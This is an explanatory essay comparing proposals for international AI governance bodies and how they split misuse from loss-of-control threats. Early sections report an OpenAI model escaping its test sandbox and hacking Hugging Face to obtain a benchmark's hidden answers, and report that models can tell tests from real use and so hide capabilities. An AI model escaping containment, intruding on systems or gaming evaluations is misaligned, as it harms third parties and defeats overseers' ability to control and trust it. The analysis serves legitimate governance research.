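# How published international AI institution proposals divide misuse and safety functions

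## Misuse, loss of control and the institutions used as models

Since 2023, researchers, AI companies, campaigners and officials have published plans for international bodies to govern advanced artificial intelligence. Most of the plans concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Some also or instead concern superintelligence, AI that would far exceed humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some planners worry mainly about misuse, in which people use AI for hostile ends, others about loss of control, in which developers cannot control their own systems, and many about both. They model their designs on a few older organisations, above all the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Many never say which part of their design addresses which threat, so it is often unclear how far their concerns explain the institutions they propose.

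### Two threats and their suspects

Misuse is harm that people or states deliberately cause with an AI system. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that it had stopped a Russia-linked espionage group from using its model Claude in a hacking campaign. According to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026), the campaign targeted more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. The hackers compromised hotel Wi-Fi providers and redirected travellers to servers they controlled. Anthropic matched the activity to a group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes this campaign and several other cases, and covers seven areas of harm, from scams to biological misuse.

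The people using Claude in that campaign meant to do harm. Anyone designing an institution against misuse therefore looks for suspects among users, such as the state-backed hackers, criminal groups and lone activists in Anthropic's account. The developer is closer to an ally, as Anthropic was when it detected the operations, strengthened its safeguards and passed intelligence to the authorities. But when a hostile state trains its own model, the developer is also the suspect.

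Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions and that they cannot reliably correct or stop. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The report gives three conditions for this. The system must have capabilities that could undermine human control, such as hiding its behaviour from monitors or copying itself to new machines. It must have a propensity to use them harmfully. And people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the access and opportunity to do so.

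A developer can create the harmful propensity without wanting to. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had fit the training equally well, and the agent had learned the wrong goal. Misalignment is the general term for a propensity that conflicts with what people intend.

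An incident in July 2026 gave a small-scale example outside the laboratory. OpenAI was testing two of its models on a benchmark that measures whether AI can exploit known software vulnerabilities, and had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. According to *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the AI system got out of the supposedly isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, to get the test's hidden answers.

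Experts disagreed about the word "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Stokel-Walker that the system had simply cheated at a task it was given. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word fitted because hacking another company was far outside what OpenAI intended. On either view, OpenAI's staff did not want the attack. The disclosed damage was limited to several credentials and some internal datasets, well short of the loss-of-control scenario that Bengio and colleagues define. They judged in February, before the breach, that AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, and the breach makes that judgement less reassuring.

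An institution meant to prevent loss of control has to examine even developers with proven good intentions, because they may be wrong about their own models. The useful evidence is about how they trained, tested and contained the system, but some of that evidence is unreliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so that a dangerous capability could stay hidden until after release.

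Misuse and loss of control overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes loss-of-control scenarios that range from accidental to intentional, including ones that people can cause by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems, which act on their own over many steps. Bengio and colleagues also allow for the possibility that someone directs an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that humans should have less of it. The Hugging Face breach shows a different kind of overlap, because a test of how useful the models would be to a hacker ended in a failure to contain them.

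Several proposals also use the related terms "accident" and "racing". An accident is unintended harm from an AI system that fails or behaves unreliably, and loss of control is the extreme case. Racing between states means that governments let their developers skip precautions they would otherwise require, because they fear falling behind a rival.

### Three jobs, and the power to stop

Standard-setting means writing rules or technical requirements for developers or states to meet. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) mentions several protocols that such standards might cover, including training methods that restrict dangerous capabilities, risk assessments before training or release, security against theft of a model's parameters (the learned numbers that make it work), and monitoring once the model is in use. An international body can set such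 rules for companies or for governments. Under jurisdictional certification, for instance, it approves a country's regulation and leaves that country to regulate its companies.

In an inspection, an outside body checks, on site or remotely, whether companies or states are following the rules. Ho and colleagues put self-reporting, as in the Paris Agreement on climate change, at the light end of the range. Reviews of whether a country has adopted and enforced suitable regulations are more intrusive, and at the heavy end inspectors find and visit large data centres. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to get harder as monitoring gets more intrusive. A government may fear that a rival is secretly cheating, and that inspectors will pass its own secrets to that rival.

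Ho and colleagues include work on reducing misuse under safety research, and Bengio and colleagues call a system safe when it is unlikely to cause harm through either misuse or malfunction. On those definitions, almost everything a governing body does is safety work, so the term doesn't help distinguish one institutional design from another. It is more helpful to define a safety function narrowly, as work meant to make AI systems reliable and controllable rather than to keep them from people who would misuse them.

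The jobs depend on one another, since an inspector needs a rule to check against and whoever writes the rule needs to know how to recognize a dangerous system. That knowledge is limited for loss of control. Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to assess when a model is likely enough to undermine control to justify mandatory measures. Some rules against misuse are probably easier to write now, such as a requirement to secure a model's parameters, although it is much harder to judge what a user intends.

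Inspectors who find a violation may have no power except to report it, and proposals that call for inspection do not always include a power to stop projects. Ho and colleagues do not list that power as a separate function. They do list issuing licences and controlling inputs such as chips and data, and a body that can refuse a licence or withhold chips has some power to stop a project. A moratorium goes further. It is an agreed ban on a kind of AI development, for a set time or until the parties have met certain conditions, and it needs no finding against any particular developer.

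### The bodies that proposals copy

The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. These checks are called safeguards, and writers on AI use the same word for similar checks on data centres or models. The agency also issues safety standards and supports technical research, and keeps this work separate from safeguards.

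The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets common standards for civil aviation and reviews whether national authorities apply them. Much of the pressure to comply comes from other states. Ho and colleagues note that states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) works in a similar way against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its members write standards and review how countries apply them, and many states that are not full members adopt the standards because they see doing so as in their interest.

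CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a laboratory near Geneva whose member states jointly pay for particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone. It does research and does not police what physicists do elsewhere.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has experts assess published research and runs no laboratories of its own. For one recent assessment, 234 scientists from 66 states drew on 14,000 papers. Scientists and government representatives then approve key documents line by line. The documents are meant to inform policy without prescribing it.

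In March 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the raw materials of atomic energy and hold a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. Bernard Baruch presented a version to the United Nations in June. The Soviet Union rejected it, fearing that the plan would preserve the American lead, and the Authority was never created.

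Researchers disagree about how much such precedents can teach. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collected the usual objections: software is harder to track than uranium, private companies lead the field, and governments do not agree about AI risks as they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases are not closely alike. For example, the failure of the 1946 plan is a reason to avoid any scheme that locks in one country's advantage, and the plan also shows that governments once seriously discussed very drastic schemes.

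The precedents also differ in whom they distrust, which directly affects the choice between focusing on misuse and focusing on loss of control. IAEA safeguards exist because a government might lie about its nuclear material, and the FATF exists because criminals hide money. Aviation safety standards deal mostly with airlines and regulators that want flights to be safe. Someone who models an AI institution on one of these bodies may also copy its assumptions about whom to distrust, perhaps without meaning to.

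### FLOP and compute thresholds

Many designs need a way to decide which AI projects fall under the rules, and the usual measure is the amount of computation used in training. Training computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A chip's speed is the number of these operations it performs per second, while the figure for a training run is the total number performed. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which special rules apply.

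Running 10,000 chips for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) without a break, at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, uses about 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the rules began at 10²⁵ FLOP, this project would use almost eight times the threshold. A single chip of the same speed would take more than 300 years to reach it.

Much of the appeal of a high compute threshold is that outsiders have some chance of noticing a run above it, because the run needs a large stock of chips in one or more data centres. Ho and colleagues point out that a small number of countries dominate the supply of chips and cloud computing. The developer can also estimate a run's compute before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

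The measure is crude, however, and becomes outdated. Ho and colleagues cited estimates in 2023 that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls roughly tenfold every two years. Part of the fall comes from better algorithms, which reach the same result with fewer operations, so the systems that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable each year. Bengio and colleagues report that larger initial training runs still help, but that recent gains have come increasingly from techniques applied after initial training and from extra computation when the model is used. A threshold that counts only initial training leaves out both.

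Thresholds also suit loss of control better than misuse. They single out developers of very large models, the natural people to scrutinize if the worry is loss of control. A spy or a fraudster can use a model that somebody else has built, often not the best one. All but one of the misuse cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 involved models outside its two most capable classes, Fable and Mythos.

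### Four questions for every design

The proposals can be compared by which threat the authors name (misuse, loss of control, or both), who inspects and whether the inspector has the power to stop a project, who does the safety research, and who sets the standards. Where the authors leave one of these open, a reader can sometimes infer a likely answer from the powers they give to a body or from the institution they copy, though the authors may never have held that view.

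## Dividing the work among four bodies

Ho and colleagues' July 2023 paper started from the functions that institutions would need to perform, whereas many designers start from an existing organisation and ask what its equivalent for AI would do. In a companion post, *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, Ho (2023) described deciding first which benefits and risks need international management, then which functions they require, and then which organisations could perform them. Three of the paper's eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, one at OpenAI and seven at universities, and one of the seven was also a contractor for OpenAI. People from two of the companies that such institutions would oversee therefore helped to design them.

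### Eight functions and four objectives

Ho and colleagues sort eight functions into two groups. The four research and technology functions are supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and giving countries access to it. The four rule-related functions are setting safety standards, helping countries implement them, monitoring compliance (through audits, evaluations, certificates or licences), and controlling inputs such as models, chips and data.

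In 2023 they found only a few of these jobs under way. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and a few other bodies had begun work on consensus, and two international standards organisations had started on norms. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands were restricting sales of some AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. There was little international help with implementation, and little oversight or certification.

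Their main table sets the functions against four objectives. The version below adds the body they propose for each function.

| Function | Proposed body | Spreading beneficial technology | Harmonizing regulation | Ensuring safe development and use | Managing geopolitical risk factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | AI Safety Project | No | No | Maybe | No |
| Consensus on opportunities and risks | Commission on Frontier AI | Yes | No | Yes | No |
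| Developing frontier AI | Frontier AI Collaborative | Maybe | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| Distributing access | Frontier AI Collaborative | Yes | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| Setting standards | Advanced AI Governance Organization | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supporting implementation | Advanced AI Governance Organization | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Monitoring compliance | Advanced AI Governance Organization | No | No | Maybe | Yes |
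| Controlling inputs | Advanced AI Governance Organization | No | No | Maybe | Yes |

Harmonizing regulation needs only standards and help implementing them. Spreading the technology needs consensus and access, and perhaps new systems where commercial ones do not suit poorer countries. Safe development and use is the only objective to which every function might contribute. For that objective, consensus, standards and implementation are a firm yes, and the other five functions are a maybe. The maybes seem to reflect doubt about whether an international effort would add anything, not about whether the work matters. For instance, Ho and colleagues favour international safety research if it would speed up progress or spread the results more widely.

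The last column nearly reverses this pattern, with a yes for monitoring and input controls and a no for research, consensus, standards and implementation. The reasoning appears to be that a government cutting corners to keep up with a rival already knows what the careful course would be. A better safety technique or a clearer standard does not remove its reason to cut corners, but knowing that the rival is also following the rules might.

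The "no" for consensus is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, where Ho and colleagues argue that broad agreement about the risks could help persuade states to accept standards and monitoring. If so, consensus affects rivalry, at least indirectly. Research might affect it too, since a cheap way of making models reliable would reduce what a state gives up by being cautious.

### The Commission on Frontier AI

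The Commission would be an intergovernmental body, modeled on the IPCC, whose experts assess the evidence on advanced AI. Ho and colleagues also cite the equivalent body for biodiversity (IPBES) and the panel that assesses ozone depletion under the Montreal Protocol. The Commission might study how AI could help poorer countries develop, how regulation affects innovation, and which dangerous capabilities future systems may have.

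The case for this body is that experts disagree about AI's opportunities and dangers, and may disagree more as its effects multiply. Governments may also have to act on some risks before any harm occurs, which is difficult without a shared view of how the technology is likely to develop.

The IPCC reviews a large body of research, but in 2023 there was little research on the risks of advanced AI for the Commission to review. The Commission might have to stimulate research by holding conferences, publishing research agendas and writing a common conceptual framework, as IPBES did. If member states nominate the experts, as they do for the IPCC, the experts could also face political pressure without a mature scientific discipline to help them resist it. A geographically broad membership would make the findings more legitimate, but perhaps also harder to agree on.

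Speed is another problem. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that IPCC assessments appear only every six to seven years, and suggests several smaller panels plus a service that warns governments of new dangers. It adds that companies hold much of the information, so a panel would need standing arrangements with them. Ho and colleagues concede that a less formal advisory panel might work better, and governments did roughly that in November 2023, when they commissioned the report that Bengio later led.

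The Commission could study misuse and loss of control equally well. It would have no power to act on either.

### The Advanced AI Governance Organization

This body would write standards for advanced AI and help countries apply them, and it might also check compliance. Ho and colleagues expect international standards to spare national regulators from working out the necessary precautions alone, put pressure on countries that lag behind, and make later agreements easier to negotiate. There is also a commercial argument for standards, since developers may not want to export powerful systems to countries with unsuitable rules. The FATF and ICAO are among the precedents for this part of the work.

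Ho and colleagues treat monitoring as a separate objective and leave open how much weight to give it. They justify it on the grounds that states are tempted to undercut one another's commitments.

The first difficulty they discuss is that international standard-setting is slow, especially with many parties, while AI changes quickly. They suggest working with faster expert bodies and letting a small group of leading states deal with urgent risks first, though they warn that such a group may find it harder to recruit other countries later.

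States also need a reason to join. Members could get access to AI technology or computing power that non-members lack, or could refuse to import AI from countries without the organisation's certificate. These incentives would probably work better on countries that need foreign technology than on the United States and China, which lead the field. According to Chatham House, a British policy institute, the United States sees no reason to bind its companies to international rules when it could regulate them at home, and China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

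Ho and colleagues hope that automated monitoring could check large training runs without exposing secrets. They admit that negotiating verification is always fraught, as with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and often fails, as with the Biological Weapons Convention. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) groups their paper with later proposals that depend on tools that do not yet exist in a form governments could rely on, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a developer has followed the rules on training. That criticism applies to monitoring, but an organisation that only wrote standards and advised regulators could start without these tools.

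The third difficulty is scope. Billions of people use AI, and the organisation would have to decide which systems are dangerous enough for international rules, when a frontier model may be outdated and widely available a year later.

The table also gives this organisation control of inputs, but the description of its tasks goes no further than monitoring, and no body in the scheme has a detailed role in deciding who may buy chips. A later plan, Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), fills this gap with a separate institution for chips, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI.

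### The Frontier AI Collaborative

The Collaborative would be a partnership of governments and companies that buys or develops advanced AI and shares it. Ho and colleagues draw on two different kinds of precedent.

One model is Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which makes vaccines affordable for poorer countries by negotiating prices with manufacturers and sharing the cost with governments. The argument for a Gavi-like body is that private AI developers may neglect some languages and regions, charge more than many countries can pay, and restrict access to their models to protect trade secrets, which rules out some useful applications.

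The other kind of precedent is an institution that holds a dangerous technology on behalf of many countries. The IAEA's fuel bank supplies low-enriched uranium to member states that cannot obtain it elsewhere, as long as they have safeguards in place. Ho and colleagues also mention the Atomic Development Authority of 1946. Under this model, the Collaborative would have a security role. It could offer its systems only to countries that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. A neutral coalition with strong AI might also ease an AI race, because falling behind a rival would harm a state less.

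The Collaborative could also use its systems defensively, to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure, detect disinformation campaigns, identify misuse or failures in deployed systems, or help monitor compliance. Its experts would get an early look at the threats that other developers' systems were likely to pose. Ho and colleagues think this would be most valuable if training costs fell so far that many groups could build dangerous models.

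"International Institutions for Advanced AI" expresses doubts about both purposes of the Frontier AI Collaborative, which are to spread the benefits of AI to poorer countries and to protect against dangerous AI. Poorer countries often lack the education, infrastructure and local businesses to make use of AI, and spending the same money on other kinds of development aid might do more good. The security purpose raises a more serious problem, because a system strong enough to protect against dangerous AI will probably derive from a highly capable general-purpose model, which would be especially harmful in the wrong hands. The Collaborative would therefore have to guard its model weights closely, and might have to exclude states with hostile aims or admit only those that had joined a governance regime. Of the four bodies, the Collaborative could most directly make misuse easier.

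Hausenloy and Dennis (2023), in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, complained that the proposals of that year gave little thought to the Global South and that nobody had said what to do in the next few months. The first complaint hardly applies to the Collaborative, whose main purpose is to serve countries that the market neglects. The second applies better to the whole scheme.

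### Joining the bodies together

The fourth body, the AI Safety Project, would be modeled on CERN and would combine researchers, computing power and access to companies' models for technical safety research. Ho and colleagues see it as an obvious partner for the Commission, since the Commission's panel could start doing research as well as reviewing it, and the Project's laboratory could start publishing reviews. The Collaborative would probably do safety research anyway, and could grow into a Safety Project with extra funding.

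All of these mergers involve the research and technology side. Ho and colleagues neither suggest nor argue against merging any of the three with the Governance Organization. They link the two sides through a bargain in which countries that accept rules are rewarded with access to the Collaborative's technology.

They say that their list of functions is incomplete and that they are not arguing that this grouping is the most promising one. They also leave open whether to create new organisations or adapt existing ones.

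### Misuse and accidents under one heading

Ho and colleagues name misuse and accidents together almost every time they explain an institution's purpose. Safety research would reduce "the risks of AI misuse and accidents", the Governance Organization would address both, and the Safety Project would make systems "reliable and less able to be misused". The accidents they describe are mostly failures of unreliable systems in high-stakes uses, a milder concern than loss of control, although they also mention misaligned systems.

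There is a good argument for this pairing, since a single precaution can often guard against both threats. Tests before release, for example, may reveal that a model helps with chemical weapons and that it ignores instructions. Both kinds of harm also cross borders, which is the main reason Ho and colleagues give for acting internationally. *What should be internationalised in AI governance?* (2024) looks at four conditions that lead states to cooperate: harm that crosses borders, companies moving to wherever the rules are lax, unequal capacity to regulate, and the need for compatible rules. All four can hold whether or not anyone intends the harm.

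Because of this pairing, the table cannot show who would deal with a spy who uses somebody else's model and who would deal with a developer that misjudges its own. Controlling inputs comes closest to a measure against misuse alone. Ho and colleagues propose it for a future in which many actors can obtain dangerous systems, and warn that it would also obstruct harmless uses. Input controls would do little about misuse of a finished model through an ordinary account. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws analogues for governing how people run AI systems after training, finds that none of the four models corresponds cleanly to them, and treats the design of institutions for that purpose as an open problem.

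Monitoring has a different rationale. Ho and colleagues argue for it most strongly when states compete and are tempted to cheat. In the companion post, Ho likewise presents it as a response to governments that undercut each other's rules. Monitoring is only a possible response to an unsafe system in a well-meaning country.

This position is somewhat persuasive. A government has its own reasons to stop its companies from losing control of a model, so if it knows what to require, foreign inspectors may add little except friction. International checks take a great deal of political effort, so it makes sense to save them for cases where governments have a motive to cheat.

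But Ho and colleagues also stress that harm from AI spreads beyond the country that produces it. A government that bears only part of the damage has a reason to regulate too lightly even if it has no rival. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, a developer unintentionally caused damage at another company, which did not require a race between governments. If accidents of this kind could become catastrophic and cross borders, the argument from shared harm supports compulsory monitoring for safety as well, and the "maybe" looks too weak. Whether such monitoring is needed depends partly on how well national regulators can judge frontier systems without outside help.

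### Seven models instead of four

Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models. Like Ho and colleagues, they classify by function, and they do not assign threats to the models. The last column below is an inference from the powers each model includes and the proposals they list under it.

| Model in Maas and Villalobos | Body in Ho and colleagues | Threat the model can address |
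|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Commission on Frontier AI | Both, by informing governments |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | None | Both, through non-binding norms |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Both, mainly through national regulators |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Advanced AI Governance Organization, if it monitors | Misuse through export controls; loss of control through limits on training |
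| Stabilization and emergency response | None | Both, once something has gone wrong |
| International joint research | AI Safety Project | Mainly loss of control, and misuse in part |
| Distribution of benefits or access | Frontier AI Collaborative | Neither directly, though conditions on access can limit misuse |

The split between misuse and safety is clearest in the enforcement model. Nonproliferation regimes and export controls keep a technology away from people who might abuse it. The campaign group PauseAI wants an international agency to approve every training run above a certain size, which would also cover developers with good intentions. Other enforcement proposals combine the two functions. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman proposes an agency with a single red line against weaponizing AI, and defines weaponization broadly enough to include building systems that people may be unable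 to control or contain.

The emergency-response model adds a plan for what to do after an incident, which the four bodies lack. One proposal would alert governments to dangerous AI systems with notices modeled on Interpol's red notices. Another would create a board whose powers would include stopping people from making very dangerous models publicly downloadable. Maas and Villalobos doubt that governments could coordinate fast enough to counter a misaligned system already in use.

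Countries can distribute AI technology to end a race, as well as out of generosity or to protect against misuse. Maas and Villalobos describe a bargain, proposed by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, between a country that leads in AI and others with no real hope of catching up. The leader shares its technology, the others stop racing, and both sides gain. This bargain addresses the rivalry that Ho and colleagues want to manage by monitoring, and it may explain why their table marks distribution as "maybe" in the geopolitical column.

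The Governance Organization appears in two rows because Maas and Villalobos list it under both coordination and enforcement. Maas's slides from the following year, *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2024), list it under enforcement alone. The ambiguity comes from the original design, since the organisation would resemble ICAO in its less intrusive role if it only wrote standards but would be closer to the IAEA if it inspected data centres.

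Maas and Villalobos also suggest some hybrids. One would combine scientific assessment, joint research and the sharing of scientific benefits, which is close to a merger of the Commission and the Safety Project. Another would combine policy coordination with monitoring, as the Governance Organization may do. A third would control exports and access, and possibly verify compliance. It would combine the Collaborative's gatekeeping with the input controls that Ho and colleagues did not plan in detail.

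Other proposals divide the field differently without separating the threats. The Carnegie Endowment paper also has four functions, three of which roughly match the work of the Commission, the Governance Organization and the Collaborative. The fourth, collective security, covers malicious use, arms races and danger from AI itself. This lets a designer at least compare the threats in one place, but the institutions the paper considers for this function range from inspectors to export controls and crisis alerts.

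Maas and Villalobos conclude that most proposals are vague and leave out the specific features an institution would need to secure AI's benefits and curb its risks. Maas's slides come closer to dividing the work by threat. They list possible goals for an agreement, including bans on capabilities such as autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself without human help, and, separately, the nonproliferation of models that can hack or help make biological weapons. The slides then present the seven institutional models but don't match them to these goals.

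## An international inspectorate modelled on the IAEA

Two months before Ho and colleagues proposed their four bodies, three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, made a simpler proposal. Their *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) argues in one paragraph that projects to build superintelligence will eventually need an international authority like the IAEA. Later authors have had to work out whom such an authority would inspect, what its inspectors would look for, and why a government would let them in.

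### OpenAI's authority above a threshold

The authority would cover any project above a set level of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems meet safety standards, limit how widely developers deploy them and set their level of security. The founders thought that tracking compute and energy use gave some hope that this could work. They suggested that companies first adopt parts of the regime voluntarily, and that individual countries then implement it.

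OpenAI's 2023 post "Governance of superintelligence" proposes that the agency focus on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. Companies and open-source projects could develop models below a capability threshold without licences or audits. The post describes the risks of 2023's systems as in line with those of other internet technologies, and warns that similar rules for weaker systems would draw attention away from the most powerful ones. Most everyday misuse would therefore remain a matter for national law.

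Existential risk can come from misuse, such as someone using a superintelligence to design a pandemic, or from loss of control, in which the system escapes its developer. The founders did not rank the two threats. Most of the authority's powers apply to the developer, which suits loss of control. Its power over security also helps against misuse, because it covers the theft of models.

The founders listed safety research as a separate task. They wrote that humanity needs the technical ability to make a superintelligence safe, and that this was an open question on which OpenAI and others were working. So the developers would do the research and the agency would test compliance with standards, though the founders did not say who would write those standards. This leaves a gap between the research and the testing, because nobody in 2023 knew what test would show that a superintelligence would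 stay under control.

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever preferred inspection to a ban. They argued that superintelligence has enormous benefits, that it costs less to build every year and that more groups are trying to build it, so stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. This argument weakens the case for their own agency to some extent, because the agency would have to find hidden projects too. Their best answer is probably that developers have less reason to hide if they can continue under supervision than if they must stop.

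In April 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Anka Reuel also proposed an agency, writing in *The Economist* that it should promote safe, secure and peaceful AI. That purpose is broad enough to cover both misuse and safety. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, supported the idea of an agency in June. In July he spoke to the Security Council mainly about malicious use by terrorists, criminals and states, but also raised concerns about malfunctioning systems.

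### Four institutions that depend on chips

None of these calls came with a worked-out plan, according to Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. Belfield's own plan, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, dates from September 2024 and was published in July 2025. It proposes an International AI Agency alongside three other institutions. The last column of this table is partly inferred from what each institution controls.

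| Institution | What it does | Who checks whom | Threat it mainly meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation of frontier AI | Requires notice and risk assessment of large training runs, strong security, and tests before release | National regulators, AI safety institutes and independent auditors check companies | Misuse, including theft of models, and unsafe systems |
| International AI Agency | Develops shared standards, monitors compliance, and promotes access to AI | The agency checks companies and data centres, which reassures governments about one another | Unsafe, insecure or secret development in any member state |
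| Secure Chips Agreement | Lets only countries with certified regulation import the most advanced chips | The agency certifies countries, while a registry and random audits follow the chips | Spread of frontier AI to places without controls |
| Allied public-private partnership | Trains frontier models in one project of the United States, its allies and companies | The partners run and secure the project together | Misuse and unsafe rivalry between single firms or states |

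All four proposals use access to chips as the incentive to comply, for companies as well as countries. A company that refused national oversight could not get enough chips for a frontier training run.

National governments would do most of the direct checking. At first, a company would have to notify its government before any training run above about 10²⁶ FLOP. Later it would have to submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear power station operators do, and eventually a regulator might have to approve the run. Governments would also ask how well the company protects its model. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organisation, and reports that no company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Only the top levels are meant to stop a capable state.

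To catch secret training runs, an auditor could send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it computes. If a hidden run occupies 5% of a data centre's chips, 60 random challenges have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of hitting at least one of them. The method works only in data centres the auditor knows about.

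The international agency would grow out of the national AI safety institutes, government bodies that test frontier models. Ten countries and the European Union had agreed to link theirs in a network. Belfield proposes that the institutes first test new models, then share data and methods, while the international AI summits turn the results into common standards. Monitoring would start as desk work, with officials checking whether a company has published the policies it promised and whether its security matches them. Auditors would enter data centres only in the last phase, to check that nobody had tampered with monitoring features on the chips. Belfield points out that the IAEA's safeguards were also limited at first, covering only research reactors and small power reactors.

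Like the IAEA, the agency would have a dual mandate. It would check on frontier AI, and it would also promote research and help countries get access to the technology. It would not try to prevent frontier development. This would give poorer countries a reason to join, which OpenAI's founders did not offer.

The partnership fits less easily with the rest. Belfield expects frontier training to cost so much by 2030 that only the largest companies and richest states could pay for it, and argues that an allied project would be more legitimate, more secure and less open to misuse than one run by a technology company or a single state. Agreements with adversaries come last in the sequence, but the agency needs China's trust much earlier, and China may well see an American-led project as an attempt to win the race. The 1946 plan for atomic energy failed because of similar suspicion.

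Belfield starts from misuse. The plan builds on national rules that, in Belfield's account, arose because governments feared frontier systems would help malicious actors make cyberweapons and biological weapons. Loss of control is one of several subjects for tests. OpenAI's founders started from superintelligence but proposed much the same instrument, since both plans involve monitoring large training runs. Belfield leaves safety research to the national institutes, which could specialize after testing the next generation of models. One might study the internal workings of models, for instance, and another might measure how much models help with biology.

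### Safety institutes with the power to pause

A second plan also relies on these institutes but gives them more power. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023 and draws on them to propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

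In Belfield's plan, the international agency monitors and certifies, while national regulators can refuse a training run. Under the treaty, the network of institutes can itself stop a project. Governments would not need to build a new agency, because the institutes already employ people who know how to test models. But each institute belongs to a government that may want its own companies to stay ahead, so the network could hesitate to pause a powerful member's developer. It would also be harder for one government to capture than a national regulator.

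Scholefield and colleagues list both malicious uses of AI, such as cyberattacks and weapons, and malfunctions, including humans losing control of AI. The audits seem to address both threats. Information security audits protect models from theft, governance audits can show whether a company acts on warnings about its own systems, and model audits address both misuse and malfunctions.

The proposals in the review also disagree on how much training compute should trigger oversight. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose a threshold of 10²¹ FLOP and PauseAI proposes 10²⁵, with others in between. The European Union's law uses 10²⁵, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, used 10²⁶, 100,000 times the lowest figure. Belfield estimates that training OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 took 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the lowest threshold would have covered a model far too weak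 to threaten anyone. Proposals also differ on how often to revise the threshold. Miotti and Wasil want governments to meet at least once a year to do so, while the compute researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest every couple of months.

Most proposals would justify a pause with evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Scholefield and colleagues report that these tests are immature. Rewording a prompt can change the result significantly, and the UK's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, one of the researchers they discuss, argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is very different from helping a novice build a weapon. Righetti wants tests that would leave policymakers in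 no doubt, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help.

Righetti assumes that officials will have to prove danger, while Miotti and Wasil would require developers to provide positive evidence of safety before going ahead. The difference may be modest for misuse, because experiments can answer much of the question. For loss of control, there is no trusted test, so the burden of proof largely decides the outcome. If inspectors had to prove danger, they could seldom pause anything, whereas requiring proof of safety might lead them to pause nearly everything.

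### Three objections to the nuclear comparison

Belfield collects three criticisms of an IAEA for AI and answers each of them. The first two are among the objections that Hatz gathered.

Belfield sees remarkable agreement among the leading states that frontier AI could threaten national security, contrary to the claim that governments do not agree on the danger. Scientists disagree about future systems, but evaluations will supply independent evidence, so an inspectorate can grow along with the consensus it needs.

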